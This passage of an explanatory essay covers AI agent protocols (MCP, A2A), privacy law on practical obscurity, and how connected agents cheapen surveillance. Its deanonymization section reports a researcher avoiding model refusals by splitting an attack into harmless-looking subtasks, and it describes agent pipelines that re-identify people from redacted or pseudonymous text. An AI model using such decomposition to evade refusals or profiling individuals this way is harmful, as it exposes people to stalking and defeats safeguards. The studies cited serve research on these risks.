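# Interoperability standards for AI agents: the risks they increase and the controls they can carry

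## What agent protocols are and how they work

AI agent protocols are published rules for how AI agents exchange messages with software tools, data sources and one another. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and which connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support MCP, and developers have published well over a hundred thousand tools for it. Because a protocol can make it easy to connect an agent to many systems at once, including mailboxes and bank accounts, its design affects privacy, security and how much control people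 keep over automated work.

### Agents, tools and standards

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to pursue a task by taking actions, usually by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name and defined inputs, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or making a payment. An agent's tools determine what it can do. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, or enables a browser or code tool and supplies the login details.

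The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026) describes an open protocol as "a shared language used by multiple software projects". A standard is a specification that an industry treats as its common reference. Some standards are adopted through a set procedure by a formal body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Others become de facto standards because so many developers build on them that others follow. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond write in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) that agent protocols have mostly developed in this second way, and that anyone implementing one can deviate from its specification. A safety rule in the MCP specification therefore takes effect only where developers implement it.

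### The arithmetic of a shared protocol

Before MCP, each pairing of an agent and a tool could need its own connector, a piece of code that translated between the two. Suppose a market has 20 agent products and 500 tools. Connecting every product to every tool separately takes

20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors.

With a common protocol, each product and each tool implements the protocol once:

20 + 500 = 520 implementations.

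Connecting *n* products to *m* tools takes *n* × *m* connectors without a shared protocol and *n* + *m* implementations with one, and the gap widens as the market grows. If there are 500 tools, a twenty-first agent product would need 500 new connectors without the protocol, but only one implementation with it. A shared protocol also reduces the work of connecting agents to each other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and 20 implementations cover them all.

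The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, because few companies would have paid to connect every pair. Most of those connections would not have been built without the protocol, so much of its effect comes from making them possible. Bucknall and colleagues also describe a network effect, in which each new adopter gains in proportion to the number of existing adopters. Even with the protocol, the owner of a mailbox or database has to grant access, and the model has to work out what each tool does from a written description.

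### One tool call through MCP

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It keeps the conversation history and coordinates the language model. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or in a company's data centre.

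Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's invoice from March, and the assistant is connected to a mail provider's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools chapter of the 28 July 2026 specification, describes the steps.

The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The server also specifies how long the client may reuse the list before requesting it again. It may leave out tools that the user's credentials do not cover.

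The host puts these descriptions into the model's input together with the user's request, and the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose one from the context without the user naming it. The client then turns the choice into a request. In shortened form it looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Name: search_mailbox
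Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{ "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "query": "plumber invoice March" },
    "name": "search_mailbox",
    "_meta": { ... } } }
```

The first block holds HTTP headers, the labels that precede the content of every web request. The second block is the body. Its `_meta` field is empty in the example, but in a real request it contains the protocol version again, the client's name and the features the client supports.

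The server runs the search and returns a result, which can hold text, images, links or structured data. The client passes the result to the model, which writes an answer or picks another tool. If the call fails because of a problem the model can fix, such as a date in the wrong format, the server reports the error inside an ordinary result so that the model can correct the input and try again.

A server can also pause a call to ask a question, such as whether to delete three files, by returning a result of type `input_required`. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database hosting company, plans to use this mechanism so that its tools act only after users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

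The four parties to a call receive quite different information:

| Party | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whatever the application displays | Anything the application leaves out |
| Model | Tool descriptions, input formats, results | What the server does behind the tool |
| Client | All messages to and from its one server | Traffic with the host's other servers |
| Server | Tool name, inputs, credentials, usually the client's name | The rest of the conversation, other servers |

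The rules in the user's row are the loosest. Technical specifications write MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Under the Model Context Protocol, a human SHOULD be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. The protocol prescribes no particular interface, so one application may ask the user to approve every search, while another shows only the finished answer.

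The limits in the server's row come from the principle, on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, that servers should receive only the context they need while the full conversation history stays with the host. But the model writes the inputs to each call, so if it copies a paragraph of private conversation into a search query, the server receives that paragraph. The specification therefore advises applications to show users the inputs before sending the call.

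### One delegation through A2A

A2A connects an agent to another agent, often one that another company runs. It treats the other agent as opaque. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the calling agent receives a description of the other agent, an identifier for the task and a series of status reports, but has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

An assistant whose user wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday might contact the airline's rebooking agent. The assistant first fetches the agent's card, a file at a fixed web address (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`). The card identifies the agent and describes what it can do, where to send messages and how to authenticate. The assistant then sends its request with the `SendMessage` operation. The request can contain text, files or structured data.

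The airline's agent opens a task, the unit of work in A2A, with its own identifier, history and state. *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026) lists eight states. The rebooking would start as "submitted" and move to "working". If the Saturday flight costs 40 euros more, the task changes to "input-required" and the airline's agent waits for the assistant to reply, perhaps after asking its user. If the work cannot continue without further credentials, the task changes to "auth-required". It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A completed task delivers an artifact, here the new ticket.

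A rebooking may take seconds, but some tasks can run for days, so the assistant need not keep a connection open throughout. It can request the task's current state with `GetTask`, subscribe to a stream of updates, or have the other agent send a notification to a web address when something changes.

The two protocols can be used together. The airline's agent may well use MCP to reach the airline's booking system, and none of those tool calls appear in the A2A exchange. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* presents this as a feature, since companies can cooperate without exposing how their agents work. As a result, the user's assistant can report that the task is complete and show the ticket, but it has no record of which databases the airline's agent consulted.

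Several other protocols serve related purposes. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) for messages between agents in March 2025, and it merged into A2A later that year. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open-source project that lets agents without a common platform communicate over the open internet. Its developers have taken it to a World Wide Web Consortium community group, whose reports are not formal standards. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a digital mandate for what an agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, also abbreviated ACP, for purchases inside a chat. AG-UI, from the company CopilotKit, connects agents to user interfaces.

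### The redesign of July 2026

The tool call above takes a single request. Under the previous version of MCP, from November 2025, a client calling a remote server first had to identify itself in an opening exchange. The server could reply with a session number, which the client had to attach to every later request. Such a session causes little trouble when one application communicates with one program on the same computer, but a large online service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests among them. The session tied the client to the copy that had issued the number, and a request failed if it reached a copy that had no record of the session.

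Operators worked around the problem by configuring load balancers to send each client back to the same copy, or by keeping a shared store of sessions that all copies could read. Since July, each request has carried the details that the opening exchange used to settle, so any copy of the server can answer it. The release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe the removal of these workarounds as the main practical gain.

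Some tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, still need memory from one call to the next. The server now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary input on the next call. The identifier used to stay in the network layer, out of the model's reach, but it is now part of the text the model handles. The specification therefore warns servers to treat it only as a name and to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket.

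Servers also can no longer contact a client unprompted. They may ask for input only while processing a request, so every question that reaches the user results from something the user or the agent started.

According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new request number. Repeating a search does no harm, but repeating an action such as a payment may send the money twice unless the server has its own way to recognise the repeat.

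The revision also moved features out of the core specification into optional extensions, each with its own maintainers and version numbers. The aim is to keep the core small and stable while new features mature elsewhere. One extension, Tasks, handles tool calls that take a long time. It had been an experimental part of the core, but real use showed that it needed so many changes that the maintainers moved it out. Another, MCP Apps, lets a server supply a small interactive page for the host to display in an isolated frame. The maintainers also marked three older features for retirement, including Logging, and promised at least twelve months' notice before removing any feature.

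Optional features, including protections, work only where both sides support them. For example, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets an employer's identity system decide which servers staff may reach, is an optional extension. A company that relies on it has to check that its applications and servers have adopted it.

#### What a gateway can read

The two headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` in the example request were also new in July. Gateways are programs that sit between clients and servers and inspect or redirect traffic. Previously, a gateway had to parse the body of each message to learn which tool an agent was calling. Now it can read the tool's name from a header. A company could use this to block every call to a tool named `send_payment`, or to limit how many times per hour its agents query the customer database.

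A server may also mark inputs, such as a region or a customer account, whose values clients must copy into headers. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data, because every machine that handles the headers along the route can read those values.

*Streamable HTTP* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's chapter on remote connections, requires servers to reject any request whose header and body disagree. Otherwise, a header could name a harmless tool while the body named a dangerous one, which would make the header useless for control. The protocol's original proposal for the headers describes the limits of this check. The values come from inputs that a language model or a malicious client may have shaped, so a match shows only that the header and body agree, not that the request is permitted. Older versions of the protocol do not require the comparison, and a gateway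 that enforces rules by header should reject requests that use those versions. Local servers that exchange messages directly with an application on the same machine use no HTTP headers, and their traffic never passes through a gateway on the company network.

A tool's name is also less informative when the tool has many uses. The name `send_payment` gives a gateway a good deal of information, but a tool that clicks on a web page could be reading the news or transferring money, and the header is the same in both cases.

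### How many tools there are and what they do

Tools of this broad kind account for much of MCP's growth. The most detailed evidence comes from Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned MCP servers and had at least one user's star, then added the listings of Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein then used a language model to remove documentation, unrelated code and entries without clearly described tools from the 73,338 candidates. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

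Stein had the model sort each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen human experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time. By number, 51% of the tools are for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The main cause was the spread of tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

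These percentages measure interest more than use, so "65% of downloads" should not be read as "65% of what agents do". Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called it. Because the records cover whole servers, the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a server with ten reading tools and ten action tools, but only uses it to read, adds equally to the counts for both types. The records also miss most servers that companies host remotely, which need no download. These limitations are less likely to explain the rise, since the same method produced the earlier and later figures.

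Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance is smaller but growing quickly. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents also increasingly help to build the tools. Stein found traces of AI coding assistants in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this growth with the internet's, which they say took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. They use Stein's figure of over 70,000 candidates. The verified count, around 19,000, is about a quarter of that, but the early internet still took most of two decades to connect that many machines.

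In its announcement of the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, which developers use to build MCP clients and servers. The kits for the programming languages TypeScript and Python had each passed one billion downloads in total. Automated systems download such kits each time they rebuild a program, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people or agents are involved. Direct measures of use are rarer, but one comes from Honeycomb, a company whose product lets engineers query data about how their software is running. By July 2026, agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries it handled each month.

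## How disconnected systems slowed surveillance and automation

Most of the connectors that a shared protocol makes unnecessary were never built, because nobody would have paid for them. The same expense kept records about people apart. Anyone who wanted to combine a person's court file, mortgage, prescriptions and car journeys had to pay someone to assemble them. Several legal scholars argue that this expense protected privacy where no law did, and a similar argument applies to automated work. If they are right, a technology that makes it cheap to connect systems removes a protection, even when it breaks no rule and its designers did not intend to.

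### Practical obscurity

The idea got its name in American law from a dispute over one man's criminal record. Charles Medico's family company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through an improper arrangement with a corrupt congressman. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for Medico's rap sheet, its summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The Reporters Committee dates the lawsuit to 1979, and the final ruling came ten years later.

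The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so Medico had almost no privacy left to protect. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It contrasted the records someone might find through a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The FBI held such summaries on more than 24 million people. The Court reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, the government would not have paid to compile them and nobody would have needed the Act to get them. Medico therefore had a privacy interest in what the government's lawyers called the "practical obscurity" of the rap sheet. The Court also gave weight to the fact that the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, long after most people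 would have forgotten the events in it.

The ruling is narrower than its famous phrase suggests. It interprets one exemption in one statute, and it kept the compilation from the public but left it with the FBI. Congress had already allowed the bureau to release rap sheets to banks, the securities industry and, with state approval, local licensing officials, so a bank could learn about Medico's past more easily than a neighbour could.

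*Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) calls the case the high point of the argument in American law, because later courts applied its reasoning only intermittently. A New York court did so in 2008, in a case about a county official who had published the names and photographs of people arrested for drunk driving on an online "Wall of Shame". The arrests were public records, but the judge objected to the scope and permanence of publishing them on the internet.

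Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, turned the idea into a general theory. Law, prices, social norms and physical or technical barriers all restrain behaviour. People put up some barriers deliberately, such as fences and encryption. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of the technology of the day. For example, a stranger who wanted someone's social security number from a paper court file had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through what could be thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. Once courts put searchable files on the web, the protection disappeared. This had much the same effect as repealing a privacy law, but no legislature had debated or voted on it. Surden calls this a rights-shift.

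While such a barrier lasts, it can be stronger than a law, because it prevents the act without police, whereas someone who expects to escape detection may ignore a legal penalty. But it tends to fail abruptly. Surden's other example in 2007 was the expense of sequencing a stranger's DNA to learn which diseases they were prone to. Sequencing a human genome cost millions of dollars then and costs less than a thousand now.

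Hartzog and Selinger consider information obscure to the extent that finding or understanding it takes effort. Only people who think the result is worth the effort will try. Online, information is easy to exploit when search engines can find it, no password or privacy setting blocks access, it identifies the person, and its meaning is clear. If any of these four conditions is missing, the information becomes more obscure. They describe the usual aim of surveillance reform as making surveillance "hard but possible". A warrant requirement does this by adding work to each search while still allowing it.

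### The cost of watching one person

The mechanism behind these arguments fits in one line:

people watched = budget ÷ cost per person.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agency has 1 million dollars. At 1,000 dollars per person,

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 people.

At 1 dollar per person,

1,000,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000,000 people.

An agency that has the resources to monitor only a thousand people must choose them and will usually need some reason for each, but with the resources to monitor a million, it could cover a large city without choosing anyone.

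In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's vehicle and followed it on public roads for 28 days. All nine justices of the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches, though they disagreed about why. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a suspect constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles, which only an unusually important investigation could have justified.

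Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from the pay and benefits of an average FBI agent, about 131,000 dollars a year for 2,600 working hours, or 50 dollars an hour. Following a car without being noticed takes about five vehicles, one for each direction and one to move ahead, so it costs 250 dollars an hour for agents and 25 in running costs. Two agents need an hour to install a GPS tracker and an hour to remove it, and the subscription costs 40 dollars a month. The table gives their estimates, and its last column applies the formula to a budget of 1 million dollars.

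| Method | Per hour, over 1 day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days | People tracked for 28 days with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $50.00 | $33,600 | 29 |
| One car, two agents | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 | 14 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 | 5 |
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 | 5 |
| Radio beeper, followed by one car | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 | 14 |
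| Simulated phone mast ("Stingray") | $105.00 | $105.00 | $70,560 | 14 |
| GPS tracker | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 | 4,166 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 | 357 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 | 1,250 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 | 33,333 |

The cost of surveillance falls sharply when police officers no longer have to be present. Beepers and simulated phone masts are electronic but still require two people in a car nearby, which keeps the price above 100 dollars an hour. A GPS tracker works unattended, and four weeks of covert pursuit by car cost 770 times as much as four weeks of GPS tracking. With phone records, the police do not need to find the vehicle.

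Bankston and Soltani turn the comparison into a legal test. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Constitution should restrict it. The test fits the Supreme Court's decisions. In the 1980s, the Court allowed police to follow beepers on public roads, and tracking someone with a beeper costs a little under half as much as following them with five cars. Using a GPS tracker is eleven times cheaper than using a beeper over one day and almost 300 times cheaper over 28 days.

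Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the complaint that their test punishes the police for being efficient by saying that improvements in policing are welcome, but a sudden and very large increase in police power needs new legal limits. Gradual change is a harder problem, because three successive fivefold cost reductions make a technique 125 times cheaper although none of them reaches the threshold. They respond by comparing whole generations of technology, putting GPS and phone tracking in the same one, but this helps only if courts agree on where to divide the generations.

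Their estimates also leave out two costs that matter for the formula, the first of which is equipment. A national network of cameras that read licence plates is expensive to build, but once it is running, tracking another driver costs almost nothing, so the cheapest course is to record everyone. Judge Richard Posner, whom Bankston and Soltani quote, compared such mass tracking to "hiring another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle".

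The other missing cost is the work of reading what the tracker collects. Suppose collection falls from 1,000 dollars to 1 dollar per person, but an analyst still needs 99 dollars' worth of time for each file. The full cost falls from 1,099 dollars to 100, so the million dollars now covers 10,000 people instead of 909, which is an elevenfold increase rather than a thousandfold one. People therefore kept a good deal of their obscurity even when collection was cheap, as long as analysts had to interpret the results. Language models now reduce the cost of that interpretation.

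### Attempts to keep records apart

Much of this protection was accidental, but legislators sometimes noticed and defended it. In 1965, a committee of American social scientists proposed moving the federal government's statistical records, which many agencies held separately, into one computer centre. Researchers wanted to link data on income, education and health without negotiating with each agency in turn. The plan, which became known as the National Data Center, met strong opposition in congressional hearings the following year. Members of Congress feared that a collection meant for statistics would turn into a file on every citizen.

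One witness, a RAND Corporation engineer named Paul Baran who had helped invent the way computer networks carry messages, warned that many separate computers, once interconnected, could threaten privacy just as a single data centre would. Congress never funded the centre, and the proposal had faded by the end of the decade. But agencies kept computerising their own files, so the end of the proposal did not resolve Baran's concern.

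The Supreme Court's opinion in the Medico case describes the Privacy Act of 1974 as a response to "the impact of computer data banks on individual privacy". The Act generally bars a federal agency from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written request or consent. One of its exceptions lets agencies share records for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which they collected them. Agencies read that exception broadly. In 1977, the federal welfare department began comparing lists of welfare recipients with the government's payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly.

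Congress responded to such comparisons with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Two agencies that want to match records to check benefit claims must sign a written agreement stating the purpose and legal authority, and a board inside each agency must approve it. Before an agency cuts anyone's payments because of a match, it must verify the information, notify the person and allow time to contest the finding. The last requirement matters because such records contain mistakes. The Supreme Court noted that even the FBI's rap sheets sometimes included information about other people with similar names.

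In the formula, the 1988 Act mostly adds a fixed cost. One agreement can cover millions of records, so the paperwork per person is close to zero. Only the checks before an agency cuts someone's payment grow with the number of people affected. An investigator, by contrast, has to justify each warrant to a judge.

Courts faced the same question when they began to publish their files online. Udell (2002), in *Engineering for practical obscurity*, quotes John Lungstrum, the federal judge who headed a judges' committee on the subject. Lungstrum said that court records had always been open but most people never bothered to go to the courthouse and look up their neighbours, and that the committee "had to wrestle with the loss of practical obscurity".

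### Expensive integration as a limit on automation

The same argument applies to automating work that crosses company boundaries. For example, an insurer that pays invoices from repair garages might spend 20,000 dollars on a custom link to one garage's invoicing system and save 5 dollars of clerical work on each automated invoice (these numbers are also illustrative). The link would pay for itself after 4,000 invoices. A national chain of garages may send that many in a month, so the insurer builds the link. A village garage that sends 40 a year would take 100 years to reach that number, so a clerk types in its invoices by hand. If the link cost 50 dollars, it would pay for itself after ten invoices, or about three months, and the insurer would connect the village garage too.

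High integration costs therefore limited automation to a fairly small number of large, repetitive flows. Companies linked airlines with booking systems, and shops with card networks, because the volumes were huge, but the many small processes around them stayed manual.

Manual steps also stopped some errors. A clerk retyping an invoice may notice that a bumper is listed at 40,000 dollars. Clerks make many mistakes of their own, but they work at different companies and have different habits, so they seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. Custom links also limited the spread of errors, since a fault in one connector usually affected only the two companies it joined. When thousands of companies use the same component, a single fault can affect all of them at once.

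This half of the argument rests more on economic reasoning than on measurement. It explains why small processes remained manual but doesn't show that this made them safer. Manual processing offers no protection when a clerk pays a fraudulent invoice. Financial markets come closest to a test, because their volumes justified full automation long ago. Observers have blamed high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, for instability and flash crashes, in which prices collapse and often recover within minutes.

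One stock exchange, IEX, responded by slowing itself down. Every order to IEX first travels through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box the size of a shoebox (Ohm and Frankle, 2018). This delays the order by 350 millionths of a second, enough to remove the advantage of the fastest traders. IEX defends the delay as fair, while high-frequency traders call it unfair to them. *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle's paper, uses its title as the term for designs like this, which do a basic job more slowly than they could in order to protect a value such as fairness or trust. Its other examples include the iPhone's growing delay after each wrong passcode.

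### What fragmentation did not prevent, and what it cost

The cost of surveillance restrains only those who cannot or will not pay it. Congress first funded the FBI's collection of criminal records in 1924, when it consisted of paper and fingerprints. By 2015, the US Justice Department had been building a national database of vehicle movements with hundreds of millions of records, according to a press report that Hartzog and Selinger cite. A state can also expand surveillance by increasing its budget instead of lowering the cost. East Germany's Ministry for State Security had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people, and it kept most of its files on paper.

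Hartzog and Selinger accept that determined searchers get through and that obscurity cannot protect any particular target. They argue that it still reduces how many people face a search. This helps most people, whom nobody has a strong reason to investigate, but offers little to a dissident or to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Obscurity also favoured those with money. Pink, in *Phrase of the day*, quotes a *New York Times* essay on how people used to hire private investigators to search courthouse files for criminal records, until a free website did it for them. The essay sees some good in the old obstacles, because people who had served a sentence could start again among strangers. But a landlord who could afford an investigator could still find out about a tenant's record, while a tenant probably could not check on the landlord. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information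 and the Privacy Paradox*, also criticises reliance on obscurity, arguing from the side of open government that if records count as public only while they are hard to reach, the openness of government depends on distance and outdated filing systems.

Separate records can also do direct harm. A hospital treating an unconscious patient may be unable to see another hospital's note about a dangerous drug allergy. More often, doctors repeat a scan or a blood test because the earlier result is in a system they cannot open. New York tried to fix a similar gap by setting up a central computer file of everyone who received certain prescription drugs that also had an illegal market, partly to catch patients who collected the same drug from several doctors. In a 1977 case that it later drew on in 1989, the Supreme Court let the state keep the file, while acknowledging that large government data banks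 threatened privacy.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, United States agencies failed to connect their records on two of the future hijackers. In early 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not ask for their names to be added to the government's watchlist until late August 2001, when both men were already in the country. The official commission on the attacks blamed barriers to sharing information and urged agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share".

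*Watching Every Move*, by the newsletter author imfk, describes a burglary crew that travelled from Florida to Wisconsin. Investigators caught the crew by combining phone data with images from licence-plate cameras in several places, and no single jurisdiction's cameras would have been enough. More broadly, states gain from being able to see their populations. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies censuses, standard identity documents and land surveys as historical sources of administrative strength. It adds that too much visibility can provoke resistance and weaken a government's legitimacy.

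These cases show that disconnection is not good in itself. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that easy connection removes a protection. The warning about al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi concerned two named men whom the agency already suspected, and it could have reached the FBI by telephone. Legal restrictions and institutional habits caused much of the failure, and easier connection would not have removed them. A hospital that needs one patient's allergies does not need everyone's prescriptions. In such cases, the remedy is a specific link with a specific purpose, which is compatible with making bulk searches difficult.

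### Replacing a barrier on purpose

A barrier that nobody designed is also unlikely to be the right one. Surden concedes that structural constraints block harmless and even valuable activities along with harmful ones. Keeping court records on paper hid social security numbers from identity thieves, but it also obstructed historians and journalists looking for corrupt judges. So the disappearance of a barrier does not prove that society has lost a protection it should restore. Surden argues that the absence of a law does not prove the protection was unwanted either, since legislators may have left the matter alone only because the activity was already difficult. Surden suggests asking whether they would have passed a law if the activity had always been easy. If so, a new rule can be more precise than the old barrier and admit historians while stopping identity thieves.

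Legislators do consider such replacements. According to an essay quoted in *Thinking About Obscurity* (Schneier, 2013), New York State was considering whether to exempt gun owners from its public records law, because technology was wearing away the barriers that had protected them. This fits Surden's observation that an implicit protection often comes to public attention only after it has started to erode.

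To rebuild the barrier in the technology itself, Ohm and Frankle suggest that regulators could require facial recognition services open to the public to wait at least four minutes before returning a name. That would be too late for someone who photographs a stranger in the street, hoping to greet them by name and win their trust, but someone sorting holiday pictures would hardly notice the wait. Regulators could lengthen the delay to hours if they were worried about people being watched in a bar or a park.

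A delay restrains people in a hurry but does little to limit volume. An organisation that wants to identify a million faces can send all the requests at once and have the answers four minutes later, at almost the same cost per person as before. Restoring the old limit on bulk searches requires a constraint that grows with the number of requests, such as a fee, a quota or a separate approval. Ohm and Frankle discuss a 1992 proposal against junk email that works this way. The sender's computer has to solve a small mathematical puzzle for every message, which takes little computation for one letter to a friend but a great deal for a million advertisements.

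## What connected agents change for surveillance

Agents that reach many sources through a shared protocol make bulk searches easier, though they help with some steps more than others. To build a profile of someone, an investigator gets access to sources, matches their records to one person, interprets them, and repeats the process as new records arrive. Protocols mainly reduce the work of access and repetition, while language models reduce the work of matching and interpretation.

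### The four steps of building a profile

Suppose a debt collector is looking for a woman who moved away two years ago. The collector might trace her through a property register, a commercial database of phone locations, a running club's published results and a forum where she writes under a nickname.

If all four sources offer MCP servers, the collector's agent can connect to them the same afternoon without custom connectors. The protocol helps most at this step, but it does not grant permission. The register may charge a fee, and the location broker will want a contract. The model also helps by choosing which tool to call. If the running club has no MCP server, a model that can operate a browser can read the club's website.

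MCP does little to help match records about the same person. It fixes the format for describing a tool's inputs, but it does not require two servers to identify a person in the same way. The register identifies people by name and date of birth, the location file uses a device number, and the forum uses a nickname. Older software typically joined such records where they shared an identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can also find a possible match from other details, such as a forum user complaining of a knee injury in the month when one runner disappears from the club's results.

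The model also interprets the coordinates, which MCP only delivers in a predictable format. For example, a phone that is at one address every night and at a dialysis clinic three mornings a week suggests where its owner lives, and that she or someone she drives there is ill.

Computers have run programs on a timer for decades, but continuous monitoring was expensive because sources changed their formats and broke the connectors, and because someone had to read the results. An agent that uses MCP can fetch the current list of tools, so many changes need no new code. A2A lets one agent notify another when a long-running task produces something new, and the model reads the results in place of a person.

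### Identifying people from redacted and pseudonymous text

Matching was the hard step when records contained no names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that it required either structured data that an algorithm could compare or a skilled investigator, and people reserved investigators for important targets. In 2025, researchers built a system of four language-model agents that inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85 to 92% accuracy. They still searched LinkedIn by hand to put names to the profiles, but later experiments automated that step too.

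In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out 24 scientists who discussed published work, then had an agent with web search look for the publications. In six cases the agent found the right one, which Li confirmed by hand. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li avoided refusals by the models by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

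Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct. Two teams then tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the agent narrowed the search to a small group, such as one paper's authors. Roughly 96% of the interviewees therefore remained unidentified. Scientists who described their publications were at much higher risk than the rest. None of these researchers had a list of true identities, so their counts of correct matches depend on their own judgement.

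To measure accuracy properly, Lermen and colleagues needed cases with known answers. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. They gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. It named 251 people, 226 of them correctly:

precision = 226 ÷ 251 = 90%

recall = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

Precision is the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all targets that the attacker identifies correctly. Each profile cost $1 to $4. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the cost is what has changed. People who link a forum account to their CV are not trying to hide, so recall is probably lower for careful users.

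A second test did not use web search and matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A program first selected the 100 accounts with summaries most similar to the profile. One model then picked the most likely account, and a stronger model checked the choice. With the confidence threshold set for 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. Recall was 4.4% for the similarity search alone and 0.1% for a method adapted from a 2008 attack on film ratings.

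More material makes matching easier. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for people who mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those with ten or more in common. Easier access to additional sources therefore also improves matching, because the model has more to compare.

#### When most people have no match

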